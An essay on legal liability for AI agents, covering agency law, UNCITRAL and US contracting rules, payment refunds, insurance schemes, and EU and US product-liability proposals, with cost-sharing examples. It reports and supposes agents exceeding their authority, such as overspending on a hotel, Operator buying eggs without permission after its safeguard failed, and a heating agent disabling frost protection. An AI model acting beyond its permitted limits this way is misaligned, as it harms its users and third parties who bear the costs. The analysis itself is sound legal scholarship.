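If the woman had asked a human assistant to book the room, a court would apply agency law, which lets one person make contracts on behalf of another, the principal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects American courts to start from the same rules for AI agents.

Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do, expressly or by implication. The woman gave no price limit, so her agent's authority depends on what it should reasonably have understood her to want. If it had booked ten hotels for her before, all under $400, a court might well find that $1,900 was more than she had authorised.

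The hotel could still rely on apparent authority, which binds a principal whose own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The woman connected her account and her card, and the hotel received what looked like an ordinary booking. A spending limit would not help her if the hotel had no way of knowing about it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz considers it unsettled how far setting up a shopping agent creates apparent authority, and thinks the confirmations built into the product will matter.

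Her later conduct could also bind her to the deal. Ratification means accepting an unauthorised deal after learning of it, so if she sees the price and stays in the room anyway, she has probably agreed to pay.

These rules fit software imperfectly. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal and owes duties of loyalty and care, and a program can do neither. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that several parties steer an AI agent, including the model's trainer and the company hosting it, and that their instructions can override the user's. The paper concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service. Who provides the service also matters. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300. The traveller is at most a third party dealing with the airline's agent, even though the agent is carrying out the traveller's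 request.

A human who claims authority they don't have can be personally liable to the person they misled. But software has no money, so if the law treats the agent as a tool, the hotel can seek payment only from the woman. That gives courts a practical reason to hold her to the booking.

### Attribution under the UN model law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these difficulties by attributing the software's acts directly to a person. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide.

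Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The woman need not have known about the individual steps, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

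Attribution identifies the person behind the booking but does not determine who is liable for what follows. The woman keeps any claim she has against the agent's provider.

Countries can also enact Article 8, an optional rule on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions are met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

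The woman would struggle with both. Good hotels in New York sometimes cost $1,900, and a hotel that regularly sells rooms at that price has no reason to suspect a mistake. She would have a much better case if the agent had booked 11 identical rooms for one guest on one night.

The first condition could become harder to meet as people learn how erratic agents are, because a hotel could argue that users should expect almost anything. The better reading is that the condition fails only if the user could have expected this kind of booking, not just an error of some kind. Consumer protection law still applies alongside the Model Law and may give the woman more help.

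### The US rules and the limits of the error rule

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to include most AI agents, and allows two such agents to form a contract even if no person knew about it. The official comments treat the software as its user's tool. A computer that orders more stock when supplies run low, for example, binds the business that uses it.

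The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises electronic agents, but only if their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out a weakness in the state rules. According to the official comments, the intention behind an automated contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". But the developer programs an AI agent and the customer uses it, and they may want different things. A developer might make its agent favour a partner's shop over a cheaper one.

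Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz making a more radical objection, that a vague request contains too little intention to support a contract at all. But courts generally judge agreement by what each side showed the other, and the hotel saw only a booking for a particular room at a stated price, not the request for "a good hotel".

The 1999 statute does let people cancel some transactions they made by mistake. Suppose the woman books on the hotel's own website, types 11 nights instead of one, and gets no chance to check or correct the booking. She can cancel if she promptly tells the hotel, follows reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and has not benefited from it. The hotel's terms can't remove this right.

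Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that this rule could also let users avoid purchases made by their own agents. That seems too generous, because the rule's text in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The official comments confirm that a mistake by the software itself falls under other rules, mainly the ordinary law of mistake. So the rule would not cover Proskauer's example of an agent that buys £250 running shoes for a user who asked for a pair under $100.

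### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo an automated contract for mistake. Quoine missed an update, which cut its cryptocurrency exchange off from outside prices. Its program then stopped placing new orders, leaving very few offers on the exchange.

B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin each if it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. The shortage of offers made Quoine's system treat two customers as unable to repay their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for nearly 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

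Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them. They found no mistake about the terms, because both sides' programs had worked as designed. The customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down.

The majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Its software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so they looked at what its programmer knew, up to the moment of each trade. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm against unexpected events.

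Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 gave its own answer the next morning, when it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have allowed the trades to be undone, because B2C2 could return the money without loss and no innocent third party had acquired rights in it.

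Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on what a programmer knew. There may be no relevant knowledge to examine, since a language model can respond differently to the same request and nobody at the developer decided that the woman should pay $1,900. But his test makes contracts less certain, because a court has to decide afterwards which prices are absurd.

Neither test would help the woman. The trades in Singapore were equivalent to paying $100,000 for a $400 room, but she paid $1,900 for a $1,900 room, and an honest hotel manager who saw the booking would have noticed nothing wrong.

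### When an agent's payment is authorised

The woman's bank might have to refund a payment even if she is still bound by the booking. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under that rule, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

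Under the official interpretation, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable, even if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. An AI agent is not a "person" under the regulation, but a bank could argue that the company running it is one, or that the woman made the payment herself using a tool. Under either argument, the $1,900 would be an authorised payment.

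The case is harder if a stranger hijacks the agent and it sends them money. The woman never gave the stranger authority, so she has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised, but the bank can reply that she gave the agent access to her account. Regulation E does not directly address this situation.

In the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe and report theft or unauthorised use without undue delay. They generally lose the right to a refund if they take more than 13 months to report it. If a card is lost or stolen, they normally pay at most £35, or €50 under the corresponding EU rules, but they can bear the full loss if they were grossly negligent. EU lawmakers agreed on a replacement for the EU rules in November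 2025, but the existing ones still apply in December 2026, during the transition period.

Carelessness matters less under Regulation E, where even writing a PIN on a card does not raise the consumer's share of the loss. A British user who pastes a banking password into an agent therefore takes a risk that an American does not. If a thief then obtained the password, the bank might call pasting it gross negligence.

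### Reporting on day one, day ten or day seventy

Under Regulation E, a consumer whose card or other means of access is stolen can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. But if she doesn't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows them, she can be liable without limit for later payments that a report would have prevented.

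The table compares the agent's $1,900 booking with two thefts of the woman's debit card. In the first, the thief makes a single payment of $1,900 on day zero. In the second, the thief also takes $600 on day six and $800 on day 67, unless she has already reported the theft. She notices the theft at once, the bank sends the statement on day five, and the bank can prove that an earlier report would have stopped the later payments.

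| She tells the bank | Her agent overspent | Theft, one payment | Theft, repeated payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | $1,900 | $50 | $50 |
| Day ten | $1,900 | $50 | $500 |
| Day seventy | $1,900 | $50 | $1,300 |

With repeated payments, waiting until day 10 would bring her share to $650, which the cap reduces to $500. If she waits until day 70, she also misses the 60-day deadline, which expired on day 65, so she owes the $800 from day 67 as well. If there was only one theft, waiting costs her nothing, because reporting sooner could not have prevented it. Waiting could still delay her refund, because a bank notified after the 60 days does not have to follow the usual timetable for investigating.

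The deadlines make no difference to the agent's booking because she authorised it. She should still act on day one, because the hotel may allow free cancellation for a day or two, and telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission should protect her from its next purchase. Paying by credit card would not change the result, since the $50 federal cap on credit card liability also applies only to unauthorised use.

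British and EU law lets customers ask for a full refund of an authorised payment taken through the seller if they did not authorise an exact amount and the payment was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending. They have eight weeks to ask. The rule fits cases where a hotel adds unexpected charges after a stay. The woman could argue that she authorised only "a good hotel", but her bank would reply that the agent approved an exact price at the checkout. Even if she got the refund, the hotel could still claim the price from her under the contract.

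### The hotel's certainty and the user's protection

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Senator Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority. Providers could not contract out of the bill's duties to users, which include following their instructions and expectations. The Federal Trade Commission could penalise a provider that breached these duties, but the penalty would not determine who pays the hotel bill.

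There are good reasons to side with the hotel. It may have turned other guests away, and it can't read the woman's conversation with her agent. If she could cancel whenever her agent misunderstood her, she could keep the good deals and get out of the bad ones by blaming the agent. Hotels would probably respond by refusing bookings from agents or charging more for them.

The case for protecting her is strongest against the company that runs the agent because, as with the Davos sponsorship, the company could have made the agent ask first. The hotel could do nothing about a misunderstanding it never saw, so it should normally be able to enforce the booking, and the company should compensate her for the agent's mistake. If she stayed in the room, the compensation need not cover the full $1,500 difference, because she got a better room than she had planned to pay for.

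At present, the company's terms may well prevent this. Proskauer notes that the terms for early agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for what the agents did and required users to cover claims arising from their use, although courts may refuse to enforce such terms. Businesses can negotiate better ones. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides drafts for them, and the European Law Institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. IMDA's working group warned that consumers, who have little bargaining power, may otherwise end up accepting most of the risk.

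Hotels and users would both benefit if agents showed sellers how much they had permission to spend. The Future of Privacy Forum describes payment protocols that can do this. If the woman's agent presented a $400 limit and the hotel still accepted a booking for $1,900, the hotel could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had her permission. If the limit was $2,000, the hotel could accept the booking with confidence.

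## Who pays for harm, and what a user's breach costs

A spending limit shown at the checkout can settle what a user owes a hotel, but it doesn't help someone the agent harms who has no contract with anyone involved. Suppose a man going abroad for the winter lets an agent control the heating in his flat and tells it to keep the bill down. The agent turns off the setting that stops the pipes from freezing, and a pipe bursts, causing $100,000 of damage to the home of the woman downstairs. The man had ignored a plainly worded notice to install an update on his heating controller that would have blocked the agent from turning off that setting. A court puts 20% of the fault on him and 80% on the company that sold the agent, its accountable deployer.

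The neighbour needs money for repairs now, but the man and the company could argue for years about who should bear the cost in the end. A good rule would let them argue without making her wait for the money.

### Paying first and recovering later

Britain already has such a rule for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who suffers injury or property damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Even the person in the driving seat can claim. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, Goudkamp contrasts this with ordinary motor insurance, where compulsory cover protects everyone except the driver.

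According to the government's commentary on the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, compulsory motor insurance has long aimed to compensate victims quickly and fairly. Suing the carmaker would often be slow. As Goudkamp points out, victims might struggle to work out which company in a group was responsible, the company might be abroad, and product liability claims in the UK are expensive and rarely succeed. But when an insurer can't recover what it paid from a foreign manufacturer, British motorists pay through their premiums.

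Once a judgment, an arbitration or a binding settlement has fixed the amount the insurer owes the victim, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. An insurer that has paid for a crash caused by a faulty sensor can therefore claim from the carmaker only if the victim could have. If nobody else was liable, the insurer bears the loss.

A victim's own carelessness, such as stepping into the road without looking, reduces the payment. The calculation is awkward because courts normally compare the victim's fault with the defendant's, and the insurer has done nothing wrong. The Act treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. It also requires the court to make the same reduction as in a claim against some other person, without identifying that person. Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment" and suggests the court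 might have to imagine a human driving as the car did. A court dividing the blame for the flood could similarly imagine a human caretaker who turned off the frost setting.

The Act is stricter with a person in charge who carelessly lets the car start driving itself when it shouldn't. If the accident was wholly due to that carelessness, they get nothing from the insurer. So the father who switched on his car's self-driving feature in freezing weather could keep his immunity from driving offences and still receive no compensation for a broken leg. His daughter and the people in the other car could claim as usual. If the software was partly to blame, the ordinary reduction would apply to his claim instead.

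The rule on software is the best model for AI agents. The policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if that person directly caused the accident by missing a safety-critical update or making a prohibited alteration. The insurer must still pay strangers in full, but it can then recover the money from that person to the extent that the policy allows. Under this rule, the neighbour would get her $100,000 for the flood, and the insurer could then seek to recover it from the man.

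These provisions have been in force since April 2021, but no car on general sale has yet been autonomous enough to fall under them. Goudkamp expects some disputes about whether the car or the human was driving. The same insurer covers both, so it will often gain nothing by arguing the point. The exceptions are when the human's fault is hard to prove or the injured person was in the driving seat.

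### What could replace motor insurance

The car scheme would be hard to copy for AI agents. Every car has a number plate, and the police can check whether the car is insured. A hotel guest whose reservation disappears may not know that an agent was involved. People also start and abandon agents too freely for each one to have its own insurance policy.

It would be simpler to make the accountable deployer buy one insurance policy for all its agents and let victims claim directly from the insurer. Users would pay for the policy through the price of the product. If one task in 100,000 costs a stranger $1,000 (an invented figure, as is the rate), the average is one cent per task, which most companies could easily absorb.

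Agents are difficult to insure because they can all fail at once. If one task in 100,000 led to a $1,000 claim, a company running ten million tasks a day would face about 100 claims a day, worth $100,000. If a faulty update raised the rate to one task in 1,000, the company would face 10,000 claims in a day, worth $10 million. Motor insurers can assume that most drivers won't crash on the same day, though self-driving cars that share software will weaken that assumption too. An insurer would probably limit what it paid for any single fault, so cover might run out when thousands of people were claiming.

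A compensation fund could pay for harm that insurance does not cover. British motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on companies that sell agents could finance a similar fund, which could also help people harmed by agents that nobody can trace to an owner. Self-driving cars need such a fund too. When Goudkamp wrote, the bureau had no arrangement for accidents caused by uninsured or untraced cars that were driving themselves.

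When someone runs an agent at home, there may be no company to buy the policy. Home insurers could add cover for small claims, so that only owners of riskier agents would need a separate policy.

Any scheme would also have to specify which losses it covers. The 2018 Act excludes purely financial loss, so a scheme copied from it would pay for the neighbour's ceiling but not for the second hotel room in Lisbon. That would be a serious omission, because the software mostly handles bookings, accounts and messages. But covering every financial loss could be ruinously expensive, because one false message can disrupt hundreds of businesses. Limiting the compensation for each victim would be a sensible start.

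### Three consequences of the same breach

The man broke one of his own duties by ignoring the update. The law could respond by removing his immunity, making him bear a share of the loss, or fining him without changing what anyone owes the neighbour. The table shows who would finally bear the $100,000 if nobody had insurance. It includes two versions of loss-sharing because it matters a great deal whether the company must first pay the neighbour in full.

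| Consequence of the breach | Both can pay | The man can't pay | The company can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loses immunity, and each is liable to her for everything | Company $80,000, man $20,000 | Company $100,000 | Man $100,000 |
| He bears a share, and the company pays her first | Company $80,000, man $20,000 | Company $100,000 | Neighbour $100,000 |
| He bears a share, and she collects from each separately | Company $80,000, man $20,000 | Company $80,000, neighbour $20,000 | Man $20,000, neighbour $80,000 |
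| He pays a $1,000 fine | Company $100,000 | Company $100,000 | Neighbour $100,000 |

The first row follows the usual English rule that a victim can recover the whole loss from any of the people who caused it, who then divide it among themselves. This protects the neighbour well, but if the company goes bankrupt, the man pays five times his share. That risk is fair for someone who misused an agent by ordering a crime or disabling a safeguard, but far too harsh for someone who forgot an update.

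Separate collection avoids that result by putting the risk on the victim. Many American states have moved towards this rule. Under it, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation in the Benavides case.

The second row is the fairest for ordinary carelessness, provided the company is insured. If the company went bankrupt, its insurer would pay the neighbour $100,000 and recover $20,000 from the man. She would lose nothing, and he would pay no more than his share. Without compulsory insurance, this rule would be worse for her than removing his immunity, because he would owe money only to the company, which would never have paid her.

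Even $20,000 could be more than a layperson can afford. The law could cap a consumer's share of the loss, much as payment law caps what cardholders lose when someone steals their card. The cap should not apply to misuse.

A fine is better suited to breaches that happen to hurt nobody. If the pipe had survived the winter, there would have been no loss to share, but the man would have taken the same risk. Fining every user who misses an update would be excessive and impractical, though, so fines would be better reserved for serious breaches, such as knowingly leaving a dangerous agent running.

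The calculation is simpler when the user is the one harmed. If the water had done $100,000 of damage to the man's own flat and none to his neighbour's, his 20% fault would normally reduce his claim against the company to $80,000.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive adapts product liability to the digital age. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers products that reach the market before 9 December 2026, so two similar agents released a week apart could fall under different rules.

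Under Article 13, in the text published by Lexaris, the neighbour could recover the full value of her damage from the company if the agent is defective, because the man is a third party to her claim. But if he claims for his own flat, the court may reduce his compensation or refuse it. The directive's recitals give the example of an injured person who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

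The directive doesn't settle whether the company can then recover the $20,000 from the man. It provides for recourse among the businesses that are liable for a product and leaves claims against anyone else to national law. The man's position might therefore differ between Lisbon and Berlin, although the neighbour would have much the same rights in both. The directive also lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its product waive, by contract, its right to seek recourse from that firm. It does not give users this protection.

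Under the directive, companies cannot claim as injured parties, and nobody can claim for property used only for professional purposes. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's agent might have to rely on national negligence law. Member states can set up schemes to compensate people for losses the directive covers when no liable company can pay, preferably without using public money.

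In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps and the renewed debate about liability with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The Parliament is divided. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member's remark that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

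### Two American proposals

The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act would cover financial and reputational injury, so the guest in Lisbon could have a claim under a similar law. If the neighbour sued both the company and the man with the heating agent, the court would have to dismiss the man at his request, as it would the merely careless gym owner, provided the company was before the court and able to pay. Ignoring an update is neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse, so he would owe nothing under the bill despite being 20% at fault. He might still be liable under state law, because the bill would override it only where the two conflict, and the neighbour could argue that an ordinary negligence claim survives.

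If the company were insolvent, the rule that lets a deployer stand in for the developer could raise what he owed from nothing to $100,000.

The bill is less clear about users who do share legal responsibility. If the man had rewritten the agent's software and caused 20% of the harm, he and the company would each be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion their own conduct caused. "Jointly and severally liable" usually means that a victim can collect the whole loss from either of them, but "portion" suggests that she could collect only $20,000 from him. If the company couldn't pay, the other $80,000 would fall on him under the first reading and on her under the second.

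Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. But even strict liability for developers doesn't by itself determine whether a careless user must reimburse them. Unless the final bill covers this, state law would probably decide whether the company could recover the man's $20,000.

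### Terms that make the user responsible for everything

A company can try to change who pays through its terms of use. In early agent products, Proskauer found indemnity clauses, which make users cover claims arising from their use of the product.

With an indemnity, the neighbour could still claim against the company. But after paying her $100,000, the company could demand the whole sum from the man instead of the $20,000 that matches his fault. He would then pay for the company's mistake as well as his own, as if the law had never named an accountable deployer.

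In the UK, he has a good argument under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. EU law has applied a similar test since 1993. A clause that makes a private customer pay for the company's 80% share of the fault looks like a clear imbalance, particularly if it is buried deep in the terms. A clause that only required him to pay for damage he caused deliberately would be much easier to defend.

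The UK Act also prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. Because the Act protects only consumers, the freelance event planner would have to rely on the narrower rules for business contracts, even though she has no more bargaining power than the man with the heating agent.

The EU's product liability directive bars contract terms that limit a company's liability towards the injured person. That would protect the man if he claimed for damage to his own flat. It probably would not stop the company from enforcing an indemnity against him after paying his neighbour, because she would be the injured person. He would still need the law on unfair terms to challenge the indemnity.

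Title II of the AI LEAD Act would apply to businesses as well as consumers. It would make a term unenforceable if it waived a right, ruled out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limited liability for harm the bill covers. This would clearly cover a clause preventing customers from going to court. Indemnities are less certain, because the company remains liable to the victim and passes the cost on afterwards. A court could reasonably decide that an indemnity limits liability in substance, but Congress could avoid the argument by naming indemnities in the bill.

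Banks have begun to give similar warnings about agents they did not supply. JPMorgan Chase told customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they shared their login details with an agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank is also blocking outside agents from logging in to or acting on customer accounts, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned that customers could be liable for agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

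A bank has a better case than the agent's own company for refusing to pay, since it neither chose the agent nor controls it. But the US statute behind Regulation E forbids agreements that waive consumers' rights under it, so a warning from the bank does not turn an unauthorised payment into an authorised one. Cases are harder when the customer authorised the agent and it made a mistake. The bank may owe nothing, the EU's product directive doesn't cover lost money, and the agent's terms may make the user responsible. A consumer in that position needs a claim against the agent's company that the company's terms can't remove.

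### Logs and the burden of proof

The 20% figure depends on evidence. Suppose the company says it displayed the update notice for a month and the man says he never saw it. If no record survives, he owes nothing if the company has the burden of proof, but $20,000 if he does. The neighbour faces a similar risk, since without a log the burst pipe might look like the fault of an old boiler.

A company that hosts the agent holds the log, so it should have to prove any breach it wants the user to pay for, just as it should have to prove misuse. When users run an agent on their own computers, they hold the log, and a rule that always favoured users would reward them for deleting it. A fairer rule would resolve doubts against whoever controlled the log if it is missing without a good reason.

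The EU's product directive partly addresses this. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form where that is proportionate. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also seek evidence from the claimant, so if the man sued over his own flat, he might have to disclose the messages he sent the agent.

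These rules help people who claim compensation for a defective product, but it's unclear whether they help a user whom the company later pursues for a share of the loss. Data protection law may partly help such a user, because people in the UK and the EU can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company must normally provide it within a month. The copy should include the man's instructions to the agent, but perhaps not every technical record of what the agent did.

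The AI LEAD Act would instead let a court infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and something other than a defect was not the sole cause. The neighbour could use this to argue that a heating agent does not normally let pipes freeze unless the agent is defective. The man's failure to update would not rule out the inference unless it was the only cause.

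Britain's 2018 Act has no rules on recording or sharing a car's data. Herbert Smith Freehills' *green light for new automated and electric vehicles act* contrasts it with German law, which requires a black box that records whether the human or the system was in control. An agent's log would have to be more detailed, because the dispute is usually about who chose a particular step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable record that links the source data to each decision, action and effect, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. In the flood case, the log should also show when the company sent the update notice and whether it appeared on the man's screen.

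The company also has to keep the log long enough for claimants to use it. They have three years to sue under the EU's product directive and would have four under the AI LEAD Act, starting when they discover the harm and its cause or reasonably should have done. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for logs, and that rule is unlikely to cover an ordinary heating agent. A company could therefore delete the evidence before the neighbour learned that an agent had been involved, and then argue that it had nothing left to disclose. Keeping every message for years would create a privacy problem, so the company could delete most of the content earlier and keep a record of the agent's actions, the user's approvals and any safety notices until the deadline for claims had passed.

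## Whether the division of duties makes agents safer

In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. According to Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), the reporter had logged Operator into his online grocery account and inadvertently given it access to his payment details. OpenAI had built a safeguard to stop such purchases, but it failed. The reporter could have prevented the purchase by removing his saved card, and OpenAI could have prevented it with a working safeguard.

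Economists judge a liability rule for accidents by the total cost it leads to, meaning the harm plus what people spend to prevent it. A user duty that only changes who pays for the harm doesn't reduce that total. A user duty makes agents safer if it leads users to take a worthwhile precaution without leading the deployer to drop one of its own.

### Care and amount of use

People can reduce accidents by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that liability rules affect these two choices differently. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers pay nothing when they hit a pedestrian. They drive too much because they ignore the small risk that each extra mile creates for other people. Strict liability makes drivers pay for every accident, so they consider both how carefully and how much they drive.

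Pedestrians can prevent accidents too. If drivers are strictly liable except when the pedestrian was careless, both sides take care and drivers drive the right amount, but pedestrians walk too much. Under negligence, pedestrians walk the right amount but drivers drive too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both amounts right, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss, so lawmakers have to choose whose amount of activity matters more.

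With AI agents, that choice is fairly easy. The guest who lost his room in Lisbon could hardly have protected himself by booking fewer hotels, but people can run an agent once a week or thousands of times a day. The harder problem is that the user and the company both create the risk.

A popular answer is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. This works best when only one party needs to act. If several parties should act, the law can require the precautions that a court can check and leave the remaining loss with one party. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) revisit who that party should be. In the standard model, it is the party whose uncheckable precautions would most reduce accidents.

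### Manufacturer residual liability

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) applies this idea to robots. Under its rule of "manufacturer residual liability", careless users pay for the accidents they cause and careless victims bear their own losses. The manufacturer pays for accidents that happen when both the user and the victim took care, even if the robot had no defect. The paper's examples of careless use include ignoring alerts, skipping maintenance, altering the software and using the robot for something it wasn't designed to do.

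Their model gives the expected harm, the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost, as:

(w × z ÷ r) × p(x, y) × L

Here w is how much the user uses the robot, and z is how much the victim does the activity that exposes them to it. The manufacturer spends r on research. L is the loss from an accident, and p is the probability of an accident, which falls as the user (x) and the victim (y) take more care. In this formula, doubling r halves the expected harm. Guerra and colleagues chose the formula for convenience and found that their main results also hold for more general ones.

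Under this rule, users take proper care because doing so frees them from liability. The manufacturer must pay for the remaining accidents, so it spends on research until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A court could not achieve this by asking whether the manufacturer had been negligent, because the court doesn't know how much research is enough.

Careful users still have no reason to limit their use. Suppose an agent causes an average of one cent of harm to strangers per task. Someone on a flat subscription who has the agent check flight prices 10,000 times a month adds $100 of expected harm and pays for none of it. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer measure use and charge for the risk. That would be easy for many agents, since companies already meter them to charge for computing power.

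The model also implies that user duties should shrink as agents improve, because better technology makes human care less useful. For example, requiring users to narrow an agent's permissions may be sensible in 2026 but not worth the effort a few years later.

Guerra and colleagues call their claims theoretical conjectures, since no country uses the rule. They also exclude robots that operate without any human control. An agent that works on a task while its user sleeps is close to this excluded case, but the user still chose the task and the permissions.

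### A worked example

Suppose a woman uses an agent to manage her email for a year. Without precautions, the agent has a 5% chance of causing a stranger $10,000 of harm. The company, as the accountable deployer, can add a safeguard for $100. The user can narrow the agent's permissions, which takes $50 worth of her time.

| Precautions | Their cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
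| None | $0 | 5% | $500 | $500 |
| Company's safeguard only | $100 | 2% | $200 | $300 |
| Narrower permissions only | $50 | 3% | $300 | $350 |
| Both | $150 | 1% | $100 | $250 |

The company's precaution costs more than the user's but does more good. A lawmaker looking for a single cheapest avoider would choose the company and stop at $300, although the best result needs both precautions.

The example assumes that both sides know these figures, care only about their own costs and can pay what they owe. It also assumes that courts always discover who took which precautions, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that the two sides can't change the rule by contract. It leaves out prices and reputation. A company whose agents kept harming strangers might lose customers, so it would probably build some safeguards even without the threat of liability.

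If the company must pay for all harm and the user has no duties, the user has no reason to spend $50 on permissions. The company faces $500 of expected harm without the safeguard and a total cost of $300 with it, so it adds the safeguard.

Now suppose the company has a defence if the user failed to narrow the permissions, so that she must compensate the stranger instead. She would then expect to pay at least $200 if she left the permissions broad, so she spends the $50 to narrow them. The company still pays for accidents that happen despite her care. The safeguard reduces the expected harm from those accidents from $300 to $100, so it is still worth the company's while to spend $100 on it. With both precautions in place, the total cost of precautions and expected harm falls to $250.

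### When the duty is too demanding

Suppose the law also requires the user to watch the agent while it works, and gives the company the same defence if she doesn't. Watching takes $400 worth of her time and halves the remaining risk. If she and the company have taken the other two precautions, it prevents only $50 of expected harm. If everyone obeyed, the total cost would be $600, which is more than if nobody took any precautions.

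A user would break a duty to narrow the agent's permissions and watch it, because doing both would cost her $450. If she narrows the permissions but doesn't watch the agent, she spends $50 and has to pay for any harm, for an expected cost of at most $350. The company can then blame her for every accident, so it saves $100 by dropping its safeguard. The chance of harm rises from 1% to 3%, and the total expected cost rises from $250 to $350.

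Shavell avoids this result in his model by assuming that the standard of care is low enough for people to meet. He notes that if it were too high, people would choose to be negligent and would in effect be strictly liable. In a model with one injurer, that person would still have a reason to take care. But here the duty moves the loss away from the company, which controls the most effective safeguard.

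Another flaw in a defence that frees the company completely, and in Guerra and colleagues' rule, is that the company would gain from careless users. When users narrow the permissions, the company's costs are $200, for the safeguard and the remaining expected harm. When they don't, its costs can fall to zero. The company could therefore save money by making the permissions page hard to find.

It is better for the company to pay the stranger in full and then recover part of the money from the user if she was careless. Suppose her share is 30%. She would expect to pay $60 if she left the permissions wide, so she still spends $50 on narrowing them. The company now prefers careful users, because its own costs are $240 if she is careless and $200 if she is careful.

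| Rule | What the user does | What the company does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all harm | Nothing | Adds the safeguard | $300 |
| Company pays nothing if permissions were too wide | Narrows them | Adds the safeguard | $250 |
| Company also pays nothing if the user wasn't watching | Narrows them but doesn't watch | Drops the safeguard | $350 |
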